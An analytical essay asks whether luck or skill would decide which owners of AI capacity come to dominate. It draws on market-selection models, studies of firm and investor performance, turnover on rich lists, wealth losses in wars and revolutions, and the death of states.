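Massari calls traders lucky if their beliefs are wrong but happen to fit the actual course of events as well as the truth does. Over an unlimited number of rounds, any one mistaken trader has no chance of this, and neither does any finite group. But a large enough variety of mistakes can cover every possibility. If a fair coin is tossed ten times and 1,024 people are each certain of a different sequence, one of them will be right. With five people, the chance that one of them will be right is about 0.5%.

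The main example uses the Pólya urn. Skilled traders can see how many red and white balls the urn holds before each draw. Each unskilled trader believes the chance of red is fixed, and together their beliefs cover every value from 0% to 100%. All traders are equally patient. Over many draws, the share of red settles at a random value, say 37%. If γ is below 1, the unskilled trader who always believed in 37% and others with nearly the same belief end up with almost everything, while the skilled traders vanish. If γ is above 1, the skilled traders win, and if it is exactly 1, both groups survive.

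The result comes from differences in saving. The unskilled traders think the market has the odds wrong and that they can earn high returns by betting on their own number. When γ is below 1, people save more if they expect high returns. The skilled traders don't expect such high returns, so they save less. Their consumption relative to the unskilled traders' falls very slowly. With γ at 0.5, it halves only each time the number of draws quadruples.

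Massari also works out a version with a finite number of unskilled traders, one of whom happens to have the right fixed belief. Luck no longer wipes out the skilled traders, but it can still take away most of their share. With γ at 0.5, if they start with half of all consumption, they keep about 17% when the market has five fixed beliefs, 1% when it has 100 and 0.01% when it has 10,000.

The conflict with biology is smaller than it looks, because the two theories concern different quantities. In Moran's model, accidents average out when the population is large, whereas in the market model a large number of beliefs makes it more likely that one is right by accident. A biologist would call the 37% trader the fittest, since it has a lasting trait that suits its environment. Its gain also counts as selection under the definitions used here for AI owners, although nobody could have known beforehand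 which belief would win.

The market theorems also leave out extinction. If an owner with 99% of the capacity could take over the rest, luck could decide the outcome even between two owners, as in the earlier takeover calculation.

Blume and Easley distrust the comparison between markets and genetics. They borrow words such as "fitness" for convenience, but describe their models as economic rather than biological. They find it unclear what a market's species or genes would be, or what would correspond to genetic inheritance. They cite the biologist George C. Williams, who thought that ideas spread more like infections and that population genetics was the special case in which an infection passes only from parent to child.

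They leave copying between traders out of their models, partly because trading in large financial markets may happen much faster than people learn from one another. In a small, slow market, such as houses in Ithaca, New York, they expect that copying could happen before trading. The market for AI capacity is probably more like the Ithaca housing market, because a few large deals a year move much of the capacity and everyone in the industry hears about them.

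### Where AI owners break the assumptions

The theorems require complete markets, in which traders can bet on every event that matters to them. AI owners cannot do this, because no exchange sells contracts that pay out if a rival's next model succeeds or if a government seizes the owner's data centres, at least not in amounts that would matter to a company the size of Alphabet.

Without such contracts, traders with wrong beliefs can win. Blume and Easley give an example in which an asset always doubles the money put into it. One trader knows this, while another is sure that the money will triple. Both have a γ of 0.5, so the optimist saves more, and the accurate trader's share of their joint wealth falls from a half to 2.5% in nine rounds. The accurate trader could win by selling the optimist a contract that pays out only if the money triples, but nobody in the example trades such contracts.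 Similarly, an AI company that overestimated the returns on data centres might build more of them than a realistic rival and gain share, although it could go bankrupt if it built them with borrowed money.

The theorems also assume that each trader takes prices as given. Sorger noticed that Ramsey's result undermines this assumption. If a few patient households own all the capital, they must know that their own saving lowers the return on it. Such an owner stops investing earlier, because each new data centre reduces what all its existing ones earn. The return then stays high enough for less patient owners to keep some capital.

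When owners are few, a less patient one can keep a large share of the capital. Suppose one owner is content with a return of 3% a year and another insists on 4%, and that capital doesn't wear out and earns a constant 40% of all income. If both took the return as given, the first would end up with everything. But if each allows for how its own saving affects the return, while taking wages and the other's plans as given, the return settles at 5% and the less patient owner keeps a third of the capital indefinitely. It would lose everything only if it insisted on more than 7.5%.

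In that calculation, each owner takes the other's future saving as fixed, but real owners would respond to each other. *Markov Perfect Equilibria in the Ramsey Model* (Pichler and Sorger, 2006) lets each household adjust its saving to everyone's current wealth, but the case of unequal patience has to be solved by computer. The published version, *Wealth distribution and aggregate time-preference* (Pichler and Sorger, 2009), confirms that less patient households keep some wealth in the long run.

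Advanced AI might remove this protection. It depends on returns falling as capital grows, which happens in the model because workers become scarce relative to machines. If AI systems replaced most workers and capital earned 90% of income, a second owner that insisted on a return above about 3.3% would lose everything. Market power would then protect only owners almost as patient as the leader, unless something else, such as energy or land, became scarce.

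When a few owners' choices move prices, there may also be no single best strategy. *Evolution and market behavior with endogenous investment rules* (Bottazzi and Dindo, 2014) studies traders who react to prices and cannot foresee them perfectly. Sometimes each of two strategies does better at the prices the other creates, so neither can eliminate the other. For example, buying unpopular chips is profitable only while they stay unpopular. In other cases, each strategy does better at the prices it creates itself. Whichever strategy has most of the wealth then tends to keep it, which is a founder effect.

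Finally, nobody in these models steals, breaks a contract or goes to war. Suppose that one owner spends 2% of its capacity every year on defence and an otherwise identical rival spends nothing. The survival index counts defence spending the same way as impatience, and after 50 years the defended owner would have 36% as much capacity as its rival. But if an undefended owner had a 2% chance each year of losing everything to an attacker, the rival would have only a 36% chance of lasting those 50 years.

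## Measurements of luck and skill in firms and investors

The crossover formula depends on how much owners' growth rates differ for lasting reasons and how much they vary by luck from year to year. Nobody has measured either for owners of AI capacity. For ordinary firms and investors, researchers have found large lasting differences in profitability but much smaller ones in growth.

Suppose a firm's result each year is the sum of a lasting part, which never changes, and luck, which is independent from year to year. Only the lasting part makes one year's results resemble the next year's. So if firms' results in consecutive years have a correlation of 0.3, lasting differences account for 30% of the variance between firms and luck for the other 70%. This is the idea behind *variance decomposition*, although most studies also split the lasting part into effects such as those of a firm's industry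 and parent company.

The lasting share of the variance, f, is enough to give a crossover time. Compare an average owner with one whose lasting growth rate is one standard deviation above average. The square of their difference, d², is proportional to f, and σ² is proportional to 1 − f, so T = 2σ²/d² becomes

T = 2(1 − f)/f.

T is 2 years if half of the variance in yearly growth is lasting, 18 years if a tenth is, and 198 years if a hundredth is.

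### Lasting differences in profit

In 1985 the economist Richard Schmalensee used American data from 1975 to estimate how much of the variation in profit depends on industry. His sample covered 1,775 businesses belonging to 456 manufacturing firms, with everything a firm did in one industry counted as one business. Industry accounted for 19.5% of the variance in return on assets (yearly profit as a share of assets), market share for 0.6%, and the corporate parent for nothing measurable. About 80% remained unexplained, and one year of data could not show whether this was luck or lasting differences between competitors. *Does Corporate Strategy Matter?* (Bowman and Helfat, 2001) tabulates his results alongside those of ten later studies.

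Rumelt's *How much does industry matter?* (1991) separated the two by using four years of the same government survey. Lasting differences between individual businesses accounted for 44–47% of the variance, compared with 4–7% for lasting differences between industries and less than 2% for corporate parents. McGahan and Porter's *How Much Does Industry Matter, Really?* (1997) extended the analysis beyond manufacturing, with 12,296 businesses over 14 years. It attributed 32% of the variance to individual businesses, 19% to industry, 4% to corporate parents and 2% to the year.

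Rumelt's result prompted many replications, which Wang and Coff (2022) review in *On the Matter of How Much Industry Matters*. Some of the disagreement among them comes from the statistics. *How Much Do Industry, Corporation, and Business Matter, Really?* (Vanneste, 2017) simulated data in which industries and individual businesses had equally large effects. One of the most common measures credited industry with 51% of the variance and individual businesses with 19% when each industry had two businesses, but 33% and 38% when each had 167. The measure rises with the number of separate averages an analyst fits, even if the true differences stay the same.

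Vanneste therefore pooled only studies that estimate the variances directly, which gave 18 samples and 225,183 yearly observations.

| Source | Industry | Corporate parent | Individual business |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Schmalensee, one year | 19.5% | 0% | could not separate from luck |
| Rumelt, four years | 4–7% | 0–1.6% | 44–47% |
| McGahan and Porter, 14 years | 19% | 4% | 32% |
| Vanneste, 18 pooled samples | 8% | 14% | 36% |

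In the pooled figures, about 42% of the variance is left over for luck, measurement error and general good and bad years.

The corporate column matters most for AI owners because a corporate parent is the closest thing in these data to a principal. Its estimates may be too low. Suppose Disney's cartoon characters improve its theme parks greatly but its films only slightly. As Bowman and Helfat point out, the method attributes the average of the two improvements to the parent and the rest to the theme-park business, even though the parent decided to share the characters.

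The large effects of individual businesses are harder to interpret because they can reflect a business's history, including what it happened to learn early on, as well as its strategy. A mine on a rich seam earns more every year whoever owns it. Similarly, if an AI owner got a site next to cheap hydroelectric power by being early, its gains from that site would be a founder effect rather than selection for its strategy.

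One of the studies in Bowman and Helfat's table, by Chang and Singh, measured market share instead of profit. Lasting differences between businesses explained 53% of the variance in market share when industries were defined narrowly and only 15% when they were defined broadly. Lasting differences in market share do not imply lasting differences in growth, because a firm that holds 40% of its market every year has a lasting advantage in size but isn't gaining share.

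### Long leads without skill

Some luck has lasting effects, though these studies mostly treat it as temporary. A firm that stumbles on a good patent may profit from it for 15 years. Jerker Denrell argued in *Random Walks and Sustained Competitive Advantage* (2004) that firms that start out identical are quite likely to develop lasting gaps in profit if their resources change at random and the changes add up.

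Suppose the relative position of two equal firms goes up or down at random each year. Over ten years, the chance that the same firm leads every year is 35%, while the chance that each leads for five years is only 6%. This is because a firm that is ahead falls behind only after a run of bad luck.

Survival can be misleading in the same way. *Chance Explanations in the Management Sciences* describes a 1991 model by Daniel Levinthal in which organisations' capital changes at random, and they close when it runs out. Older organisations eventually become less likely to fail, although none has learned anything, because those that survive have built up more capital by luck.

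A fair test of skill must therefore allow for luck that carries over from one year to the next. Henderson, Raynor and Ahmed (2012) ran such a test in *How long must a firm be great to rule out chance?*, using American companies from 1965 to 2008. They ranked the companies' performance by percentile each year and measured how often companies moved between ranks. They then simulated companies that moved between ranks at the same rates. Each simulated company's next rank depended only on its current one, and none was inherently better than the others. Real companies had more long runs of high performance than simulated ones, but the simulated companies had such runs often enough that many observers would mistake them for skill.

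Raynor and Ahmed (2015) report in *Charting superior business performance*, written for the consultancy Deloitte, that a company in the top tenth by return on assets has a 52% chance of staying there the next year. At that rate, its chance of staying there for nine more years is about one in 370, compared with one in a billion if ranks were redrawn at random every year. There were roughly 4,900 listed American companies in 2013, so one or two could be near the end of such a run without being inherently better than the rest.

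By Raynor and Ahmed's standard, only about 5% of the companies that popular management books celebrate had performed well enough for long enough to rule out chance. Many of the other 95% probably had a real advantage that was too small to distinguish from chance in a few decades of noisy results.

Real advantages also end. A company that Raynor and Ahmed call Alpha was exceptional almost without a break from 1985 to 2004, then dropped sharply and stayed down. In *Sustained competitive advantage*, Wiggins and Ruefli (2002) followed 6,772 firms in 40 industries over 25 years. Only a very small minority achieved superior performance, and it rarely lasted long.

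### Do chief executives matter?

If an owner's results depend on the person in charge, its advantage may disappear with that person. Bowman and Helfat also tabulate studies from 1972 to 1988, which attributed between 5.7% and 43.9% of the variance in profit to chief executives. In one of them, Nan Weiner followed 193 manufacturers from 1956 to 1974. They had an average of 2.8 chief executives each, and differences between chief executives explained 8.7% of the variance.

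In 2014 Markus Fitza argued that most of the measured effect of chief executives could be chance. A chief executive's average over a few years includes a lot of luck, so a method that compares these averages will find differences even between equally able people. In Weiner's data, industry, firm and year left 31% of the variance unexplained. If all the chief executives had been equally able and each year's luck had been independent, chance alone would still have produced an apparent effect of about 3% of the total variance. If luck had instead had a correlation of 0.5 from one year to the next, the apparent effect would have been nearly 8%, almost the whole measured effect.

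Timothy Quigley and Scott Graffin replied in 2017 that a statistical model better suited to executives grouped within firms, and firms within industries, gives a chief-executive effect much larger than chance would produce. Fitza answered the same year that chance still accounted for most of the effect. The dispute is unresolved, partly because a typical firm has had only a few chief executives. If Fitza is right, an AI owner's growth might change little when its founder leaves.

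### Growth is much closer to random

In 1931 Robert Gibrat proposed what is now known as *Gibrat's law*, that a firm's percentage growth is random and doesn't depend on its size. *Chance Explanations in the Management Sciences* finds good support for the law's main claims, that average growth is about the same for large and small firms and that lasting factors explain little of the variation in growth.

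The simplest version of the law fails in two ways. Very good and very bad years are much more common than a bell curve implies, so a single extreme year could decide a contest between a few owners. Growth also varies less in large firms than in small ones. Michael Stanley and colleagues found in 1996 that volatility falls roughly with the 0.15 power of size, so a firm a thousand times larger than another is about 35% as volatile. If the larger firm were a thousand independent small ones, it would be only 3% as volatile. Most of a giant firm's luck must therefore come from events that affect many of its parts at once, which matches the earlier assumption about owners with a single plan.

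More productive firms don't grow much faster either. In 2015 Giovanni Dosi and colleagues compared manufacturers in France, Germany, Britain and the United States, and found that productivity explained no more than about a fifth of the variation in their growth. Improvements in productivity mattered more than its level, so a firm that had long been more efficient than its rivals did not necessarily grow much faster than they did. Fontanelli notes a similar failure of selection in foreign trade, where some unproductive firms export while some productive ones don't.

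Growth can look random even where competition is intense. In Kaldasch's (2012) *Evolutionary Model of the Growth and Size of Firms*, products gain sales when buyers prefer them to the average product on the market. If prices and other conditions keep shifting the advantage from one product to another, sales follow Gibrat's law, even though selection operates all the time.

Profit also persists more than growth because profitable firms often can't expand at the same rate of return. A restaurant with a wonderful chef may earn twice the usual profit every year and never open a second branch. Its owner spends the money or invests it elsewhere at ordinary returns.

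The most important uncertainty in applying these studies to AI may be whether more profitable owners will also grow faster. If AI systems can do almost any kind of work, an owner with better strategies might be able to reinvest all its profits at the same high return and so outgrow its rivals. If good opportunities are limited, or if rivals quickly copy what works, AI owners' growth will look more like that of ordinary firms.

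### Investors

Investors are closer to AI owners in one respect, because their returns compound directly into wealth. Fama and French (2010), in *Luck versus Skill in the Cross-Section of Mutual Fund Returns*, studied American funds that pick stocks, from 1984 to 2006. They simulated 10,000 histories in which the funds' returns varied as much as they did in reality but no manager had any skill. Before costs, the real funds had more very good and very bad records than the simulated ones. The simulations best matched the real records when they assumed that managers' true skill has a standard deviation of 1.25 percentage points a year, with a plausible range of 0.75 to 1.75. Under that assumption, only about 2% of managers would beat the market by more than 2.5 points a year before costs. After costs, the average fund lost to comparable passive investments by nearly a point a year.

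An older method is to rank funds by their recent returns and see whether the winners keep winning. Hendricks, Patel and Zeckhauser did this in *Hot Hands in Mutual Funds* with growth funds from 1974 to 1988, and found that the best eighth went on to beat the worst by six to eight percentage points a year in risk-adjusted returns. Mark Carhart showed in 1997 that much of this persistence came from the stocks that winning funds already held, since stocks that have recently risen tend to keep rising for a while. Fama and French argue that such tests can also miss real skill, because a ranking by short-term results mostly reflects noise.

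Mutual funds probably differ less from one another than AI owners would. The funds buy the same few thousand stocks using mostly the same public information, and before costs, one active investor can beat the market only if another falls behind it. AI owners can keep their methods secret and can differ in how much they reinvest as well as what they invest in.

Private equity firms, which buy and manage whole companies, seem to differ more. Arthur Korteweg and Morten Sorensen estimated in 2017 that the expected returns of top-quartile and bottom-quartile firms differ by seven to eight percentage points a year after fees. They accounted for the fact that a firm's successive funds share some luck because they overlap in time. Fund returns were still so noisy that investors would have had trouble telling which firms were good.

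The best-known estimates for private wealth as a whole come from 12 years of Norwegian tax records. Andreas Fagereng and colleagues reported in 2020 that individuals' returns on their net worth had a standard deviation of 22 percentage points. People at the 90th percentile of wealth earned 18 points more than people at the 10th. Much of that gap probably comes from poorer people whose debts are large relative to their net worth. But returns also differed within narrow types of asset, persisted over time and were somewhat correlated between parents and children.

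Saving seems to matter at least as much as returns. Elin Halvorsen and colleagues, also using Norwegian records, compared the richest 0.1% of households at age 50 with those in the middle. Higher saving rates and inheritances each explained more of the wealth gap than higher returns did. This fits the theory that markets favour patience, although people with high incomes can save a larger share of their income without being more patient.

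### Crossover times from these estimates

The table applies the crossover formula to the estimates. As before, it compares an average owner with one whose lasting advantage is one standard deviation above average.

| Evidence | Lasting difference | Yearly luck | Crossover time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Profit, all lasting factors | 58% of variance | 42% of variance | 1.4 years |
| Profit, corporate parent only | 14% of variance | 42% of variance | 6 years |
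| Mutual funds, before costs | 0.75–1.75 points | 5 points | 16–89 years |
| Private equity firms | 3–5.5 points | 25 points | 41–139 years |
| Growth of large firms | 3–10 points | 30 points | 18–200 years |

The profit rows use Vanneste's pooled figures and assume that every firm reinvests all its profit. The fund rows use 5 and 25 points for yearly luck, which are rough guesses. The range for private equity also depends on whether Korteweg and Sorensen's gap is between the averages of the two quartiles or between their boundaries. The last row assumes that 1% to 10% of the variance in growth is lasting, which is one way to quantify "little".

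The crossover times range from about a year to two centuries. Those in the profit rows are probably too short, because they treat every difference that lasted through a study of a few years as permanent, and because accounting profit leaves out many gains and losses in the value of a firm's assets. The growth row is the closest to what AI owners would be competing over. Several decades therefore seems the most reasonable guess if AI owners resemble today's large firms. The crossover time could be under ten years if they can reinvest at high returns indefinitely.

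If advantages fade, the crossover may never come. Suppose one owner starts with a 5-point advantage that halves every ten years, and both have a volatility of 30%. The better owner's chance of being ahead peaks at about 61% after 18 years, then falls back towards 50% because luck keeps accumulating after most of the advantage has gone. If the advantage were permanent, the chance would keep rising.

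The formula also gives the length of record needed to tell that one owner is better. At the crossover time, the expected gap between two owners' average growth rates equals one standard error. The usual scientific standard is about two standard errors, which takes four times as long. With a volatility of 30%, detecting a 5-point advantage would take 288 years of data. Fama and French could estimate the spread of skill from 23 years of data because they had more than a thousand funds to compare, but five AI owners would be too few.

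The owners themselves might not know whether their results come from skill or luck. In a 1982 model by Boyan Jovanovic, which Fontanelli surveys, firms learn how productive they are only from their own noisy results, so some unproductive firms stay in business for a long time.

The AI labs' records are far too short to separate skill from luck. In Josh You's figures for 2026, Anthropic's spending on compute grows fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, a gap of 29 points in log growth. If each lab's yearly luck has a standard deviation of 40 points, two equally good labs would show a one-year gap at least that large about 60% of the time. If the gap did reflect a lasting advantage, that advantage would take about four years to add up to the typical difference due to luck, and we would need about 15 years of data to be reasonably sure of it. Few people expect labs to keep growing at these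 rates for that long.

### Skill is not the same as an owner's goals

People notice owners after they have succeeded, so the largest ones are likely to have had good luck as well as good strategies. Suppose that firms' lasting growth rates have a standard deviation of 5 points, and that the effect of luck on growth each year has a standard deviation of 30 points. A firm that has outgrown the average by 15 points a year for 20 years is now about 20 times as large as an average firm that started at the same size, but the best estimate of its lasting advantage is only 5.4 points a year.

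The most successful owners may be the ones that took the most risk. In Raynor and Ahmed's data, a company in the bottom tenth by return on assets has a 5.9% chance of being in the top tenth a year later, twice the chance of a company in the middle. Some companies have more variable results than others, so they appear in both the top and bottom tenths. A list of today's leaders would include many of these companies, but not the ones that took equal risks and failed.

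Most of this research measures profit, which can be a poor guide to who is gaining control. Amazon would have looked mediocre by return on assets for much of its first two decades, when it reported small profits or losses while growing into one of the largest companies in the world. A firm that paid all its high profits out to shareholders would have looked excellent without adding any capacity. These measures are even less useful for states, because a government can gain AI capacity by taxing or seizing it.

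A real and lasting advantage may belong to people other than the owner. A private equity firm may lose its skill if two partners leave, and a lab may lose its skill if a few dozen researchers do. If AI systems eventually do that work, owners might buy skill instead, and the differences between owners would shrink if they could all buy the same systems. But an owner that kept the best systems for itself would have a more durable advantage than any employer of people has had.

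In biology, a neutral gene can spread because it lies close to a useful one on the same chromosome, which geneticists call *hitchhiking*. An owner's goals could spread in the same way. A founder who wants to preserve classical music might also be unusually good at choosing chip designs. Competition would then favour the founder for that skill, and the future would have a lot of classical music even though wanting to preserve it gave the founder no advantage.

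With few owners, hitchhiking could outweigh any direct selection for goals. Suppose that goals explain a tenth of the lasting variation in owners' growth and that unrelated skills explain the rest. If one owner's goals favour growth by one standard deviation more than another's, that owner would be ahead only 59% of the time, even after luck has averaged out completely. A longer contest would not raise that figure, because differences in skill compound as steadily as differences in goals. Only a larger number of owners would help, by making it likely that some skilled owners held each kind of goal.

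## How the largest holders are replaced

For AI owners, who the holders are matters more than how much they hold, because a new holder may have different goals. Many people assume that great fortunes last until a war, a revolution or a confiscation breaks them up. The historian Walter Scheidel made the best-known case for a similar view in *The Great Leveler* (2017), arguing that only mass warfare, revolution, state collapse and deadly epidemics have ever greatly reduced economic inequality. His subject was how much the rich own, which can fall by half while the same people stay rich.

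### Falling off the Forbes 400

*Forbes* magazine has listed the 400 richest Americans since 1982, and the country has had no war at home and no mass confiscation in that time. Arnott, Bernstein and Wu (2015), in *The Myth of Dynastic Wealth*, found that only 34 of the original names were still on the list in 2014. The average age on the first list was 62, so many of the others had died, which makes families a fairer unit. Of the 297 families on the first list, 69 were on the 2014 list, with 39% of that list's wealth. The other 61% belonged to fortunes that had joined since 1982.

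Most of the families that left the list were probably overtaken rather than ruined. The wealth needed to make the list rose eightfold after inflation, so a family that barely qualified in 1982 had to increase its fortune by about 6.8% a year to stay. Arnott and colleagues estimate that the average family's fortune grew only about sixfold, or sevenfold on the most generous assumption about the families that left. *Forbes* stops reporting on most people once they fall off, so Zheng (2021) had to collect data by hand to follow them.

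The families could have kept more of their wealth. Their fortunes grew about five percentage points a year more slowly than a simple portfolio of shares and bonds would have without taxes or spending. Arnott and colleagues blame spending, taxes, charitable gifts, fees, bad investments and the division of estates among heirs. They are money managers arguing against the economist Thomas Piketty's fear of a hereditary elite, and some of their figures exaggerate the decline. For example, they report that the Rockefellers' wealth fell 97% relative to the average American's income between 1918 and 2014. But the 2014 figure covers only David Rockefeller, the last family member on the list, and leaves out hundreds of relatives with smaller fortunes.

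Luck alone could produce most of this turnover. *Displacement and the Rise in Top Wealth Inequality* (Gomez, 2016) estimates that fortunes on the list have a volatility of about 27% a year, close to the 30% in many of the earlier examples. If the 1982 families' average wealth had risen exactly as fast as the entry level and only luck had separated them, about 62% of the families would have been below the entry level by 2014, compared with the 77% that had actually left. This calculation also uses Gomez's estimate of how unequal the largest fortunes are.

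There is also some evidence of selection. Gomez finds that households entering the top tend to innovate more than those they displace. Most of the displacement happens within industries, so luck in choosing an industry doesn't fully explain the newcomers' rise. But the list of top households leaves out innovators who failed, and a founder's talent for innovation may not pass to the heirs. If it doesn't, each founder's advantage lasts only a few decades, and selection then starts again with someone else.

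Turnover among the richest families has slowed. In *Rising Inequality and Declining Mobility in the Forbes 400*, Fernholz and Hagler (2024) ranked the 200 richest families every year and compared each ranking with the one five years later. The correlation rose from about 0.55 at the end of the 1980s to above 0.7 by the 2010s, and fewer new families were reaching the top 50 or the top 100. They warn that the list may have become more stable partly because *Forbes* got better at compiling it, or because more of its members died in the early years.

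Gomez (2023), in *Decomposing the Growth of Top Wealth Shares*, found the same slowdown with a different measure, the yearly contribution of newcomers to the growth of the top 400's share of wealth. It fell from 3.2% in the 1980s to 1.5% in the 2010s. About half of the fall came from lower volatility. The rest came from higher inequality, because the gap between the richest and everyone else had widened and even a lucky outsider had to gain more wealth to reach the top 400. Even so, Gomez attributes half of the recent rise in the top share to people overtaking one another, so the rich as a group can gain share while many of them lose their places.

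AI owners could avoid much of this peaceful turnover. A firm has no heirs to divide it, and a founder who wants only to build more data centres will spend little on luxuries. The Forbes families also lost their places because newcomers could build Microsoft or Walmart starting with very little money. If building a competitive AI system takes tens of billions of dollars, most potential newcomers would need backing from an existing owner.

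### Wars shrink fortunes more than they replace owners

Piketty's *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) showed that the world wars and their aftermath reduced private wealth in Europe from six or seven years of national income before 1914 to two or three by 1950. Piketty attributed only a minority of the fall to physical destruction, and more of it to low saving, the loss of foreign investments, and policies that kept share prices and rents down.

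Germany lost two wars and went through hyperinflation, dictatorship and partition within 40 years. *Wealth and its Distribution in Germany, 1895–2021* (Albers, Bartels and Schularick, 2026) finds that the richest 1% held close to 50% of private wealth in 1895 and hold 26% today. Nearly all of the decline happened between 1914 and 1952. According to the 2022 version, *Wealth and its Distribution in Germany, 1895-2018*, the share fell by more than 11 percentage points between 1914 and 1934, mostly because the market value of businesses collapsed while their factories survived. It fell by another 10 points during the Second World War and its aftermath. Bombing and the dismantling of plants account for about 3 of those points, and a wealth tax for another 3.

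A fall in prices reduces owners' wealth on paper but doesn't by itself change who controls the assets. If the market value of an AI lab's data centres fell by half, the lab would still control the same number of chips, unless it had borrowed against them and its lenders took over. The wealth tax also left most owners in place. It took half of each household's 1948 net wealth above a small allowance, but the government let people pay over 30 years, so many could pay out of income and keep their companies.

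Many of the old owners' families stayed rich. *Where Wealth Comes From* (Tisch, 2025) compares a list of about 4,500 German millionaires, which a former Prussian official compiled from tax statistics in 1912, with a magazine's 2019 list of the 1,032 largest German fortunes. On the 2019 list, 82 families, or about 8%, had ancestors on the 1912 list. About 10% of the 884 richest people in 1912 have descendants on the 2019 list. August Oetker, who had grown rich from baking powder, was already on the 1912 list. Over a third of the companies behind the 2019 fortunes date from before the First World War, although some of their founders were not yet rich. Heinrich Deichmann, for example, opened a shoemaking shop in 1913 that grew into one of Europe's largest footwear retailers.

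The table compares these figures with the American ones. The last column gives the constant yearly rate of loss that would leave the same number of survivors.

| Starting group | Period | Still on a rich list | Yearly rate of loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People on the first Forbes 400 | 1982–2014 | 34 of 400 | 7.7% |
| Families on the first Forbes 400 | 1982–2014 | 69 of 297 | 4.6% |
| Ten richest American families of 1918 | 1918–2014 | 1 of 10 | 2.4% |
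| 884 richest Germans of 1912 | 1912–2019 | about 10% | 2.2% |

The two bottom rows each cover about a century, and about one in ten survived in each. German survivors were more likely to be counted, because Germany's modern list has about ten times as many places per inhabitant as the Forbes 400 and Tisch traced family ties more thoroughly than Arnott and colleagues did. The American group, though, started at the very top and had further to fall. The data are too rough to show which country had more turnover, but they show no sign of the far higher German turnover we would expect if violence were the main cause.

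Historical evidence from the United States supports this. Gomez uses the spread of returns between companies to estimate how fast newcomers displaced the rich throughout the 20th century. The rate peaked during the Great Depression, was low during the Second World War and the postwar boom, and peaked again during the technological changes of the 1980s and 1990s.

Which German owners lost their wealth depended on both strategy and accident. The hyperinflation of 1923 wiped out bonds and savings, while owners of factories and land kept their assets and saw their debts vanish. The currency reform of 1948 did much the same. Holding real assets therefore protected owners twice in 25 years, which looks like selection. But owners whose factories were in what became the Soviet zone lost them, while equally careful owners further west did not. The Nazi state robbed Jewish families because they were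 Jewish, and murdered many of them. Their losses were deliberate, but they count as drift under the definitions used here because they had nothing to do with how the victims ran their businesses.

### Revolutions and the families that recovered

Revolutions replace owners much more completely than wars do. Within about a year of taking power in Russia in 1917, the Bolsheviks abolished private ownership of land, took over the banks and most large industry, and repudiated the state's debts. China's Communists redistributed the landlords' land in the late 1940s and early 1950s and had absorbed nearly all private industry by 1956. Landlords in both countries lost their land regardless of how well they had invested.

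Owners could escape only by holding wealth elsewhere. The Rothschilds exchanged their oil business in Baku for shares in Royal Dutch Shell shortly before the First World War. The Nobel family, the other major oil producers there, still had theirs when the Red Army arrived in 1920. Spreading wealth across countries protects owners in many different crises, so selection could favor it. The timing of the Rothschilds' sale, five years before the revolution, was probably luck.

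In all these cases, families have tended to do better than their property. In *Persistence through Revolutions* (2020), Alberto Alesina and colleagues studied the grandchildren of China's pre-revolutionary elite. The revolution largely removed the advantage of the elite's children, but the grandchildren earn 16% more than other people and have about 11% more years of schooling. Alesina and colleagues conclude that families passed on skills and values, and that ties between relatives also survived.

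Emancipation after the American Civil War wiped out the wealth that slaveholders held in human beings. *The Intergenerational Effects of a Large Wealth Shock* (Ager, Boustan and Eriksson, 2021) compares white Southern households that were equally rich in 1860 but owned different numbers of slaves. Those with more slaves had lost substantially more by 1870, but their sons had almost entirely caught up by 1900, and their grandsons completely by 1940. Connections seem to have mattered more to this recovery than skills and entrepreneurship. The working-paper version finds that sons recovered partly by marrying into other former slaveholding families.

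The abolition of slavery was selection against a strategy, because owners' losses depended on what they owned. It ended legal slaveholding throughout the country but hardly changed which families were rich. Owners who are forced to give up one practice may take up another, and many former slaveholders also kept their old political aims.

The longest record comes from Florence. Barone and Mocetti (2021), in *Intergenerational mobility in the very long run*, matched surnames in a 1427 tax survey with those in the city's 2011 tax records. People whose ancestors were at the 90th percentile of earnings in 1427 now earn about 5% more than those whose ancestors were at the 10th. The difference in property wealth is about 12%. People who share a surname may not be related, but the effect persisted or grew slightly when Barone and Mocetti gave more weight to rare names and to names specific to Florence.

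An advantage of 5% is surprisingly large after six centuries. The link between ancestors' and descendants' earnings is about 0.04, where 1 would mean that a family's whole advantage survived. If each of some 20 generations passed on the same fraction of its advantage, that fraction was about 85%. If each had passed on only half, the link would be about one millionth. Barone and Mocetti suggest that families moved up and down much less in the 15th century than they do today, which would have slowed the early decline in the advantage.

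These studies, however, measure social position rather than control. A Florentine pharmacist descended from a wool merchant of 1427 may earn slightly more than the neighbours, but is not carrying out the merchant's wishes. The grandchildren of Chinese landlords did not get the land back. In both cases, the families kept a social position while their goals and their power over others changed.

AI owners might also find it harder to recover than ruined families did. Those families could rebuild because soldiers and officials could not confiscate their education or their relatives' goodwill. If AI systems do most of the skilled work, an owner's abilities will depend mainly on model weights and chips, which a government can seize. An owner could hide copies of its models abroad but would still need computing power to run them.

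### The death of states

States can be principals too, and they last much longer than fortunes. The political scientist Tanisha Fazal counts a state as dead when it formally loses control of its foreign policy to another state. In *State Death* (2007) she points out that half the countries on a map from 1816 no longer exist. Most of them disappeared before 1945, which implies a rate of roughly 0.5% a year until then, or an average lifespan of almost 200 years.

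Fazal found that states lying between two rivals were the most likely to die. Each rival fears that the other will take the territory first, so both have a reason to seize it, whatever the state in the middle does. Poland disappeared in 1795 because Russia, Prussia and Austria divided it among themselves. Location is a lasting trait but not a strategy, so such deaths are closer to a founder effect than to selection. An AI owner could face the same danger if it controlled something that two larger rivals both needed, such as the only factory making a particular chip.

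Violent state death has been rare since 1945. Fazal credits a norm against conquest, which the United States did much to enforce. The norm could weaken, and if AI gave one state an overwhelming military advantage, the others might be unable to enforce it.

A state can also survive while its goals change. Russia kept much of its territory and remained a great power after 1917, but its new government had very different goals. Elections can change a state's goals peacefully. An American president leaves office after at most two elected terms, so the goals of the US government can change more often than those of a company whose founder stays in charge for 40 years.

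### Longer tenures mean fewer new goals

In biology, generation time is the average age of parents when their offspring are born. Many mutations arise during reproduction, so species with short generations usually produce new variants faster per year. Among AI owners, succession plays a similar role, because heirs, new chief executives and new governments often want different things from their predecessors. (The figure of about 11 years for a generation of owners measured something else, the speed at which luck changes shares.)

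Suppose there are five owners, and each succession has a 30% chance of bringing substantially new goals. New goals then appear about 7.5 times a century if owners last 20 years on average, but only about once every 130 years if they last 200. Competition can select only among goals that some owner holds, so when tenures are long, it selects mostly among the goals the founders happened to have.

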